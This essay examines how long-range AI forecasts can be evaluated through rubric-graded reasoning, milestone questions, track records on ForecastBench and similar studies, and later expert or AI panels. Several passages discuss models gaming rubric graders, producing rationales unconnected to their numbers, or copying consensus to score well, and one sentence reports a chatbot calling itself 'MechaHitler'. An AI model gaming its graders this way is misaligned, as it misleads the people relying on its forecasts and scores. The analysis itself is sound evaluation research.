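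The comparison also has too few runs to rule out a real effect. If half of the 150 runs had contained errors and all the runs were independent, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were five runs per question on average, and runs on the same question are not independent.

Rubric training may have improved the forecasts by some route other than sounder reasoning. The trained models wrote longer reasoning and updated their notebooks more often, and they could look up market prices. In one run, the GRPO model forecast whether a character in a television series would say "leprechaun". It began at 4% and ended at 95% after finding that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the price on Polymarket was high. It was right, but the price alone would have led it to much the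 same answer.

Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each stretch of research can point training in the same average direction as the real outcome would, with less noise. The proof assumes that

grade = expected final score after the stretch − expected final score before it.

Small errors in the grades do little harm. But someone who could calculate these expectations for a question about 2040 could already tell good forecasts from bad ones, so for long-range questions the proof assumes most of what needs to be shown.

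The benefit of better reasoning is easier to establish in mathematics than in forecasting. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that a model trained on the quality of its reasoning solved more problems than one trained only on final answers, and less often reached right answers through faulty steps. Unlike a valid proof, however, a sound argument about the future can still reach a false conclusion.

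In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had an AI system map the events that led to each outcome after the question resolved, then gave forecasting agents credit for having identified the most important ones. Agents identified more of these events when their forecasts were correct than when they were incorrect. But agents that could search were less accurate when they also had to draw their own causal map (64.4%, compared with 68.8% for search alone). This grading requires the outcome, so nobody can use it to judge a forecast about 2040 before the outcome is known.

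### Why a good grade may mislead

A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its number. The model may recall 7% from an article and then write a paragraph about base rates that arrives at 7%. *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of data series, penalises contradictions between the explanation and the numbers, but an explanation invented afterwards can still match its number. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of only 0.29 between whether forecasters said they had used a comparison class and whether one was detected in their text.

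Researchers can test whether a forecast depends on the evidence given for it without waiting for the outcome. They could delete or reverse the main piece of evidence in a model's notebook and ask for the forecast again. If the probability doesn't change, the model probably didn't rely on that evidence.

Graders may also prefer arguments that are long, fluent or familiar. In AI training, the preference for length is known as verbosity bias, and *Judging the Judges* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards, cites work on it from 2023. Chai and colleagues told their judge not to reward length, but the total output per run grew by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO. This isn't proof of bias, because the extra reasoning may have been useful. Developers sometimes encourage length deliberately. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that its rubric worked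 best together with a penalty for overly short reasoning.

The link between good rationales and accuracy may weaken once a model is trained on the grades. In the tournaments, people who mentioned base rates had usually looked for them. A model rewarded for mentioning base rates may learn to add one to every answer, even when it doesn't fit the case. Similarly, forecasters who expected grades wrote longer rationales without becoming much more accurate.

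Errors shared by the forecaster and the judge are a more serious problem over long horizons. If both learned from the same pessimistic articles about cold vaccines, the judge will rate a rationale for 7% as well supported. A rationale for 20% would have to use less familiar evidence, and the judge may mark it down for weak sources. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training judges on experts' choices between pairs of rationales, but the judge would also learn the experts' mistaken beliefs.

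One item in Chai and colleagues' rubric gives credit for anchoring the probability to a base rate, an explicit breakdown into scenarios, or a "market/consensus reference". Relying on consensus is sensible for a question that resolves tomorrow on a busy market. But for a question about 2040, a model could earn these marks by citing an expert survey and staying close to it.

Even a fair and well-informed judge can assess only the argument. A forecaster can identify the right risk in its rationale and still get the forecast wrong, as in the hyperinflation case discussed later.

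### What a long-range test would need

A direct test would use rationales written decades ago about outcomes that are now known. Graders would have to mark them without knowing what happened, because anyone who knows the outcome will tend to favor the arguments that turned out right. Grading blind is difficult for historians and harder for a language model trained on accounts of what happened. Researchers would also have to fix the rubric in advance so that they couldn't choose items that happen to fit the old outcomes.

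If the correlation between grades and the accuracy of single forecasts were still 0.19 at long range, evaluators would need about 110 independent questions for the correlation to reach twice its standard error. The 25-year proliferation forecasts provided far fewer.

The questions used to test a judge should include many on which the consensus was wrong. Otherwise a judge that gives higher grades to conventional forecasts would seem to recognise good reasoning. Researchers could then compare rationales whose forecasts were equally far from the consensus and check whether the better-graded ones were more accurate. Researchers should also include rationales from models trained to get high grades from the judge, since developers will want to grade such models.

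Researchers could test the judge for some weaknesses without knowing any outcomes. They could add a false statistic to a rationale, or remove a base rate from it, and see whether the grade falls. They could also have the judge grade two arguments of equal quality, one for 7% and one for 20%. If the 7% argument consistently got the higher grade across many such pairs, the judge would be grading the conclusion as well as the reasoning.

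## Short-range track records and milestone questions

A judge can grade an argument about 2040 but cannot yet check whether its conclusion is right. Real outcomes are a stronger test, and some are known before then. Someone deciding whether to trust the 7% forecast for halving respiratory infections could check the system's record on questions that have already resolved, such as those about elections and share prices. They could also ask it a milestone question, such as whether regulators will approve a vaccine against common colds by 2030.

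Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists short-range track records and milestone questions separately because they need different assumptions. Relying on a track record assumes that skill on unrelated short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, while relying on a milestone assumes that forecasters understand how it bears on the distant outcome.

### Same milestone score, different forecasts

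Let H be the event that infections halve by 2040, and M the approval of a vaccine by 2030. A consistent forecaster's probability for the milestone is

P(M) = P(H) × P(M given H) + P(not H) × P(M given not H).

The table shows two forecasters who both arrive at 50%. The last two rows follow from Bayes' rule.

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(H) | 20% | 60% |
| P(M given H) | 90% | 60% |
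| P(M given not H) | 40% | 35% |
| P(M) | 50% | 50% |
| P(H) once M has happened | 36% | 72% |
| P(H) once M has failed to happen | 4% | 48% |

Both forecasters give the milestone a 50% chance, so each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not regulators approve a vaccine. Yet one thinks H three times as likely as the other, and they will still disagree after the milestone resolves. Their probabilities for H will differ by a factor of two if regulators approve a vaccine and by a factor of twelve if they don't.

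The milestone score depends only on P(M), and many combinations of the other three numbers give the same P(M). Asking for those numbers doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can score "M given H" until H is known. The answers do commit forecasters to a probability for H once M resolves. If a vaccine wins approval and Forecaster 1 then says 60% instead of the 36% her numbers imply, either those numbers did not describe what she believed or she has since learned something else. But this is another consistency check, and she could pass it with the wrong numbers.

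A milestone tells us more when forecasters agree on the link. Suppose Forecaster 2 accepts Forecaster 1's 90% and 40%. His probability for M then rises to 70%, so the two will get different scores. In general, with an agreed link,

difference in P(M) = difference in P(H) × (P(M given H) − P(M given not H)).

Here the difference in P(M) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If Forecaster 1 is right, her expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 100 independent milestones of this kind, each belonging to a different long-range question. If M were only ten percentage points more likely with H than without it, the difference in P(M) would be 0.04, and she would need about 2,500 milestones. A good milestone therefore has a very different probability with H than without it, for reasons the forecasters agree on. Many obvious candidates fail this test. For example, continued funding for vaccine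 research is nearly certain either way.

Milestones can also favour the wrong forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime did survive, so a milestone question about its survival would have given the first forecaster a penalty of 0.64 and the second only 0.01. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster better understood what a surviving regime would do.

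Milestone results can also mislead when a system copies consensus forecasts. An AI system could copy its milestone forecast from an active prediction market and its forecast for 2040 from an old survey. The market is probably accurate, so the system would do well on the milestone, and its users might then trust the 2040 forecast even though the market's accuracy is no evidence for the survey's.

### When a milestone can replace the outcome

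Medical researchers have a long-standing version of this problem. They want to know whether a drug makes patients live longer, but they can measure its effect on blood pressure or tumour size much sooner. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when such a surrogate can replace the real outcome. The central condition is that, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome:

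P(outcome given surrogate and treatment) = P(outcome given surrogate).

The condition failed badly in an American trial of two heart drugs in the late 1980s. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Because irregular heartbeats predict death in such patients, doctors expected the drugs to save lives, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The drugs affected survival in ways that the heartbeat measurements did not capture.

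For a forecast, the inputs take the place of the treatment. These are the evidence and assumptions that the forecaster starts from, and the condition requires them to bear on H only through M. Everyone should then give the same probability of H once M is known. Call it h₁ if M happens and h₀ if it doesn't. Each forecaster's long-range probability follows from the milestone forecast:

P(H) = P(M) × h₁ + (1 − P(M)) × h₀.

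Two people who agree on P(M) must then agree on P(H). An error in P(M) produces an error in P(H) that is h₁ − h₀ times as large, so whoever forecasts the milestones better also forecasts the outcomes better. With Forecaster 1's figures of 36% and 4%, a ten-point error in P(M) produces a 3.2-point error in P(H). The two forecasters in the table violate the condition, since after an approval one would put P(H) at 36% and the other at 72%.

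A vaccine approval is a poor surrogate for halving infections. Even after approval, the outcome in 2040 depends on how fast the vaccine's protection fades and how many people would accept another yearly injection. Cheap air filtration could also halve infections without a vaccine.

Several milestones together may predict the outcome better than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed a surrogate index, which uses older data to predict a long-term outcome from many short-term measures. For a job-training programme in California, they could estimate the effect on employment over nine years from participants' employment in the first six quarters. For infections, an index might combine vaccine approvals, uptake, infection rates in the first places to use the vaccine, and indoor air standards.

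Such an index needs past cases in which both the milestones and the outcome are known, and the relation between them must still hold. Job-training programmes have thousands of participants, but the world has seen few attempts to halve a whole class of common diseases. Researchers can make the condition more plausible by adding milestones closer to the outcome, such as infection rates in 2038, but these arrive too late to help a funder today. (Recursive forecasting uses the model's own next forecast as the milestone, which avoids choosing one but not the long wait.)

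### Does people's skill carry over?

To find out whether good short-range forecasters are also good long-range ones, researchers need people with scores at both ranges. Rethink Priorities found little public data of this kind. It collected 47,548 predictions by 1,846 people from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, but only 1,369 of the predictions were made more than five years ahead.

People who made more predictions had better Brier scores, apparently regardless of how long the questions ran, so skill or diligence may carry over from short questions to long ones. But the longest predictions also scored better than the shortest, at 0.140 against 0.162. This is probably because the questions differed, since the distant future is unlikely to be easier to predict. For example, a person who asks about five years from now may choose an event that is very unlikely to happen. Comparing scores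 across horizons is therefore of little use unless the questions are alike.

In the same data, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger on questions that took longer to resolve. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction for each time range, using forecasts from people who had made at least 25 predictions. The correction lowers a 60% forecast to 55% if the question resolves within a year and to 41% if it takes more than five. Rethink Priorities warns against taking these figures too seriously, because the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated. But the figures show why someone who has learned to correct their three-month forecasts may still be poorly calibrated at six years.

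Tetlock and colleagues' study of 25-year forecasts covers the same people at three horizons. The table gives Brier scores. The constant forecast assigns every country the event's actual average rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
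| Nuclear weapons, constant forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, constant forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation led at five years and were further ahead at 25. Specialists in border disputes had no lead at any horizon, and accuracy on borders fell about two and a half times as fast as on proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who do better early on lose accuracy more slowly. This is the best evidence that a short-range lead carries over to long range, but both leads were in the same subject, and the shorter range was five years. An AI system's record on next month's elections differs much more, in both subject and time range, from a forecast about colds in 2040.

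The horizons also overlap more than the table shows. The questions were whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 or 25 years, so Pakistan's test in 1998 counted at all three horizons for forecasts made in 1997. Four of the five positive answers at 25 years were already positive at ten. The fifth was North Korea, for forecasts made in 1988. A forecaster who predicted the early tests therefore got credit for them again at 25 years, so some of the link between short-range and long-range accuracy comes from scoring the same events more than once.

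The questions may also have been easy. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that at 25 years, 97% of the time, proliferation specialists gave a higher probability to a country that changed status than to one that did not. The figure for the other forecasters was 89%. The article attributes these results to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

Short questions also leave one skill untested. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

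1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of an event within five years becomes a 41% chance within 25 years. Most people in the study who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this calculation requires, though the proliferation specialists came closest to it. A forecaster who answers only three-month questions can have an excellent record and still make this mistake on every question about 2050.

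Tetlock and colleagues also tried to use forecasters' track records to settle a question that is still open, the chance of a nuclear war, which they had asked about in 1997. Proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities than the others at ten years (5% against 13%) and 25 years (11% against 18%), and no war happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups nearly agreed at 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which had the better record made no difference. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists the worse average score (0.85 against 0.73).

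To go beyond 25 years, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. The curve predicts that proliferation specialists will still do better than a constant answer of 50% after a century, while forecasts about borders will become no better than that answer shortly after 50 years. I put little weight on these projections because the curve has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to scores at three horizons, and because 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. Predicting that no country would ever change its nuclear status would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

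### Accuracy and views on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on risk. This doesn't show that skill disappears at long range, because the analysis compared accuracy with opinions that nobody can score yet. If the accurate forecasters had all given low risks, that would have been some reason to prefer low estimates, but they disagreed.

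The test was also weak. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and individual participants did not beat the two simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. A skill measure that barely separates good forecasters from a trend line will not correlate strongly with anything. Even with a better measure, a sample of 169 people could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1.

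Questions about AI separated the two groups more clearly. On four tests of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. One result was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given it a 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. These questions are more relevant to AI risk than the one about the price of hydrogen, on which both groups were too optimistic. But all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to four.

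The questions resolved so far also don't show how AI progress affects extinction risk. Two people could both have expected the gold medal and still disagree about extinction, as the two forecasters in the vaccine example disagree about infections. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

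### What ForecastBench has scored so far

The longest planned record for AI systems is on *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Forecasters give eight forecasts for each question built from a data series, and these resolve after 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days. In principle, the same forecaster therefore answers the same kind of question at every range from a week to ten years, which the studies of people mostly lack.

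So far, only questions at the five shorter horizons have resolved. The superforecasters took part in July 2024, so the three-year questions from that round resolve in July 2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034. Even one-year questions resolve slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. One benchmark question from September 2025 was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher on 28 September 2026. By that date, newer systems had overtaken GPT-4.5, the leader in autumn 2025.

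ForecastBench's rankings depend heavily on questions that resolve quickly. Bastani and colleagues explain that the benchmark waits 50 days before listing a new model because it takes about that long to estimate the model's accuracy reliably. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October, so its first ranking could include only questions that resolved within seven weeks. Rankings can also change as slower questions resolve. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did in April. The company adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and topics with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but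 the benchmark's 50-day wait supports its point about horizons.

Prediction-market questions have a different weakness. Under the original design, a forecast on an unresolved market question gets a provisional score equal to its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. Karger and colleagues justify this by noting that crowds move towards the truth as resolution approaches. That is reasonable for a question with a week to go, but on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, a model could get a nearly perfect provisional score for years by agreeing with the crowd.

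Long-range questions will eventually provide fewer independent results than the number of questions suggests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that versions of one question that differ only in their date can depend on each other. Different questions can also be linked. For example, a recession in 2027 would affect many of the three-year questions about prices, employment and shares at once, and models that happened to make pessimistic forecasts in 2024 would look skilful.

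### How quickly a score goes out of date

A model's score also becomes a less reliable guide to its later performance as the world changes, even if the model stays the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how fast this happens. They ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering questions about medical research, and used each model's score on material from one year to predict its score on material from a later year.

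The errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew most. On a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was twelve months old instead of one month old. The direction of change varied by task, with two versions of GPT-5.6 doing better on more recent material when answering news questions but worse when predicting which papers a scientific article would cite.

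Old scores can also lead people to pick the wrong model. When Thomas and colleagues chose among models by their average over all past years, they picked one at least two percentage points below the best about twice as often as when they accounted for dates. Over months, using the latest score improved predictions of accuracy but not the choice of model, because much of the change affected all the models alike. So over short periods, a ranking may stay useful after its scores are out of date.

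None of these tasks involved forecasting, and a model that searches the web may lose accuracy more slowly than one that relies on memory. But a funder can take a 7% forecast at face value only if the model's score itself stays stable, and this evidence suggests that it may not do so for even a year.

### Whose record is it?

By the time a model has a three-year forecasting record, few people will want to use it. They will want to treat the record as evidence about its replacement, and whether that is justified depends on what has stayed the same between the two models.

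The simplest case is a forecaster that hasn't changed since it earned its record. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it, give it current news and rely on its old record, though that record may go out of date as the world changes. The drawback is that newer models may forecast better. On ForecastBench's adjusted scale, where lower is better, GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released two years later, scored 0.101. A user may reasonably prefer a newer model with no long-range record to an older one with a mediocre record.

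A track record can be credited to a forecasting method if the method keeps working when its underlying model changes. Suppose a company's research routine improves the Brier score by 0.020, 0.018 and 0.022 with three successive models, each compared with the same model used alone. The company could reasonably expect an improvement of about 0.02 with a fourth model on similar questions. If the improvements were instead 0.040, 0.015 and 0, the newer models would already be doing most of what the routine adds, and its early successes should not count in favour of the current product. Companies can run this comparison on short-range questions within weeks, but only the older models' long-range answers could show whether the routine also helps with ten-year forecasts.

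Crediting a developer requires more caution, because each generation of models counts as roughly one observation, however many questions it answered. If a developer's scores vary with a standard deviation of s from one generation to the next, and k earlier generations have been scored, the error in predicting the next one from their average has a standard deviation of

s × √(1 + 1/k).

With s = 0.02 and five generations, this is 0.022, which is larger than the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. Asking each model more questions would not reduce it. The calculation also assumes that the developer has reported every generation, including the failures, and has not changed how it trains them. If the developer switches from training on real outcomes to training on a judge's grades, its track record starts over for the purpose of this calculation.

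Retired models are already useful for comparing forecasters. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters of July 2024 answered no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through models that had answered questions from both periods.

The most valuable use of retired models may be to test whether short-range skill carries over to longer ranges. In 2027 researchers can check whether the models that did best at 30 days in the first ForecastBench round also did best at three years. With the 17 models in the original study, a correlation of 0.5 between 30-day and three-year performance would have a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.79. The interval would be wider if related models count as less than one independent observation each, though results from later rounds will narrow it. Even a strong correlation would describe models from 2024 and might not hold for more capable ones. In the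 Freeciv games, greater capability went with better numerical forecasts at 30 turns but worse ones at 210. Researchers should therefore check whether the most capable models in each round lose accuracy faster than the rest before they apply an old model's rate of decline to a new one.

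## Judgment by later expert panels

Track records and milestone questions both depend on clear outcomes, which some long-range questions will never have. No instrument can detect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), and by 2040 doctors may define a respiratory infection differently. In such cases, a panel of people has to judge the outcome.

A panel can settle a vague question after its resolution date. It can also give an opinion before that date, when it knows more than the forecaster did, and organisers can score the forecast against that opinion. Finally, it can go back to old predictions that were not written to be scored and mark them right or wrong.

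### When the verdict is the answer

Open Philanthropy notes that a human judge could in principle make almost any imprecise forecast precise, though often at prohibitive cost. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to AGI with a question that resolves according to whether most members of its expert panel agree that AGI exists. The earlier question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is similar but relies on one person's judgment.

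When a question asks what a panel will decide, the panel's verdict is correct by definition. But the forecast can mislead readers who treat it as the probability of AGI. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of judging that the AI systems of 2040 are AGI. A majority of 11 experts will then agree 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 experts 98% of the time. The correct forecast depends on the size of the panel, even though the AI systems are the same. Real panelists influence each other, so the difference would be smaller. But anyone forecasting a verdict to be given in 2050 still has to guess who will be on the panel and what they will mean by AGI.

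### What judging errors do to a score

On most other questions there is a fact that the panel can get wrong. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9, and the panel errs 10% of the time whether or not the event happens. It will judge the event true with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 and reports it honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.154 against the panel's verdict. Reporting 0.82 instead would improve the expected score to 0.148, so forecasters gain by allowing for the panel's mistakes.

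In general, if q is the true probability and e the panel's error rate, the panel judges the event true with probability

e + (1 − 2e)q.

Even if a panel is equally likely to err in either direction, its errors don't cancel out. They pull every probability towards 50%, and affect rare events most. With a 10% error rate, the panel would judge a 7% event true 15.6% of the time, and a 1% event 10.8% of the time. The errors can also reverse a ranking. The same panel would judge a 90% event true 82% of the time, so a forecaster who says 80% would get a better expected score than one who correctly says 90%.

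Organisers who know the error rate can correct this distortion by solving the formula for q. They can also reduce errors by adding judges. If judges err independently 10% of the time, a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But adding judges does not remove errors they share. If half of each judge's errors come from a common misreading, even a hundred judges will err about 5% of the time.

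### A later opinion in place of the outcome

A funder who doesn't want to wait until 2040 could ask a panel in 2031 how likely infections are to halve, and score the 7% forecast against the panel's answer. That answer is a fair target if the panelists know more by then, as in the markets that pay based on a later forecast. In a 2019 experiment, forecasters predicted the verdict an evaluator would reach later. With only one evaluator, forecasters have as much reason to study the evaluator's habits as to study the question.

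The method depends on how much the panel learns after the forecasts are made. If vaccine trials have reported by 2031, the panel may have moved its estimate to 40% or to 2%, and comparing the original forecasts with that estimate will be a real test. If little has happened, the panel may repeat the consensus of 2026, and forecasters who copied that consensus will score well. Organisers could check for this by asking the panel the same questions at the start and measuring how much its answers change.

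### Grading old predictions

Judges can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when they know what happened. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions about 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them, each in a different random order, and found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide.

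For the second date, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements on a five-point scale, from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false". The standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97. Full agreement would give 0, and an even spread over the five grades would give 1.4. The volunteers agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they called false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that it rarely mattered if a student had no computer.

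About half of the grades were "false" and 12% were "true". The blogger Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, argues that the 12% figure is meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He instead averages the grades for each statement and finds that only 3 of the 105 round to "true".

His objection seems too strong, since the volunteers gave 86% of all possible grades. The two figures mostly measure different things. If a third of the volunteers call a statement true and the rest call it false, those grades raise the overall share of "true" grades, but the statement's average grade is far from "true".

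The choice of grader can matter even more. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu graded a list of predictions that others had cited to support this claim and judged 7% of them accurate.

The consultancy Arb Research applied the same idea to nonfiction predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*). Arb searched 475 files of their writing and, with help from contractors, marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

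Those percentages leave out the third category. Luu would also leave out ambiguous predictions, but would count near misses as wrong. If a writer has 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, the score is 50% if near misses are left out and 40% if they count as wrong. Luu also objects to Arb marking as right a prediction that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could have contradicted it.

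Arb paid readers for corrections and published the changes. Heinlein had predicted that a "multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb had marked this as right. When a reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes, Arb changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was simply wrong.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

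*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI progress leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario for each quantitative prediction, and concluded that the overall pace was about 65% of the predicted pace.

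The authors chose the less flattering summary of their results, although they were grading their own work and may have been too lenient. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central to AI progress. This is reasonable, but a rule fixed in advance would have left less room for doubt.

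The choice also affects the long-range forecast, because the authors use the grades to update it. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same arithmetic with 84% gives roughly May 2027 to mid-2028. (The authors then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

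Other grades depended on what the authors counted as the original prediction. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace compared with a central version of their original model, but only 0.66 times compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error. They also judged that AI was speeding up AI research more slowly than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025. A reader replied that such estimates are based on very little measured data.

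In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on track but found some hard to grade. *AI 2027* had predicted that chatbots would no longer misbehave as badly as they did in 2023–2024 unless users encouraged them. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own, and AI Futures Project leaves open whether this counts against the prediction. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

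### AI systems as judges

Human grading is slow, so researchers have tried having AI systems do it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and to resolve them in January 2026. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt from the other two, searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

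The three agents disagreed on 131 questions. The two with the same prompt gave different answers on 70 questions, while each differed from the third on 100 or slightly more. As in forecasting, identical copies provide a weaker check than varied ones. The Claude agent gave the majority answer in 74% of the disputed cases that had one.

To measure the AI system's accuracy, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes per question on average. The system made four errors. It got one "yes" and one "no" wrong, and it answered two questions that it should have cancelled because the required data were unavailable. Treating this one person's answers as correct, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

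Gemini 3 Pro was also the best of the forecasters tested, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. A judge might favour a forecaster built on the same model, but that is unlikely to explain this lead. If 2% of the judge's answers were wrong, those errors could account for the lead only if the two models' forecasts differed by nearly 40 percentage points on every one of those questions, always in Gemini's favour.

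The error rate may be much higher on questions that require panels. Before a question entered the set, one AI agent had to rate it highly for clarity, and another had to be very certain that an AI system could resolve it. A question about whether AGI exists would probably have failed both checks.

Even among the selected questions, the agents had trouble when they had to search a database or establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, an account of the same work, adds that Gemini tended to accept search snippets at face value, while Claude sometimes looked up archived copies of web pages.

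AI systems can also grade vaguer predictions, though the evidence is thin. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 find and grade Asimov's predictions in a newspaper article. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had listed, and gave seven of those ten the same grade as Arb. Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so this is not an independent test. With ten predictions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%.

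None of these studies scored an AI forecaster against a later panel on long-range questions. Armstrong, Luu, Arb and the AI Futures Project graded predictions that people had made, and Bosse and colleagues used questions that all closed within about three months.

### Errors that lean one way

The 10% example assumed the panel is equally likely to err in either direction, but hindsight makes vague predictions look better than they were. Luu describes how people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he once spoke of a future accounting system in which wealth is based on energy. Hardly anyone would have described Bitcoin from those words before it existed. If judges recognise every true prediction but also accept 30% of the false ones, a prediction with a 7% chance of coming true has a 35% chance of being judged true.

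Panelists' loyalty to a school of thought can determine a verdict in advance. Some AI researchers have argued for years that language models can never be generally intelligent, and they would have to admit a mistake to agree that one is. If six of eleven panelists will never agree, a forecaster can predict the panel's verdict from the list of members alone.

A third bias is that panelists can be influenced by the forecasts they are judging, which may happen more as AI forecasts become common. Suppose a panel in 2031 would put the chance of halving infections at 20%, but has read an AI system's forecast of 7% and moves a third of the way towards it, to 15.7%. The system's penalty falls from 0.0169 to 0.0075, while a rival that had said 20% now gets 0.0019 instead of zero. The panelists may have had good reason to move if the system's research was sound, but their estimate is then no longer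 an independent test of the system. This bias most helps the forecaster whose forecasts are most widely read.

### Setting up a panel

Organisers can prevent some of these problems by writing the criteria when they collect the forecasts. For infections, they could name the data source, say what to do if it disappears, and decide whether a near miss counts as a miss. For AGI, they could list the tasks a system must perform and leave only the unclear cases to the panel. They should also set the panel's size and its rules for replacing members and combining votes.

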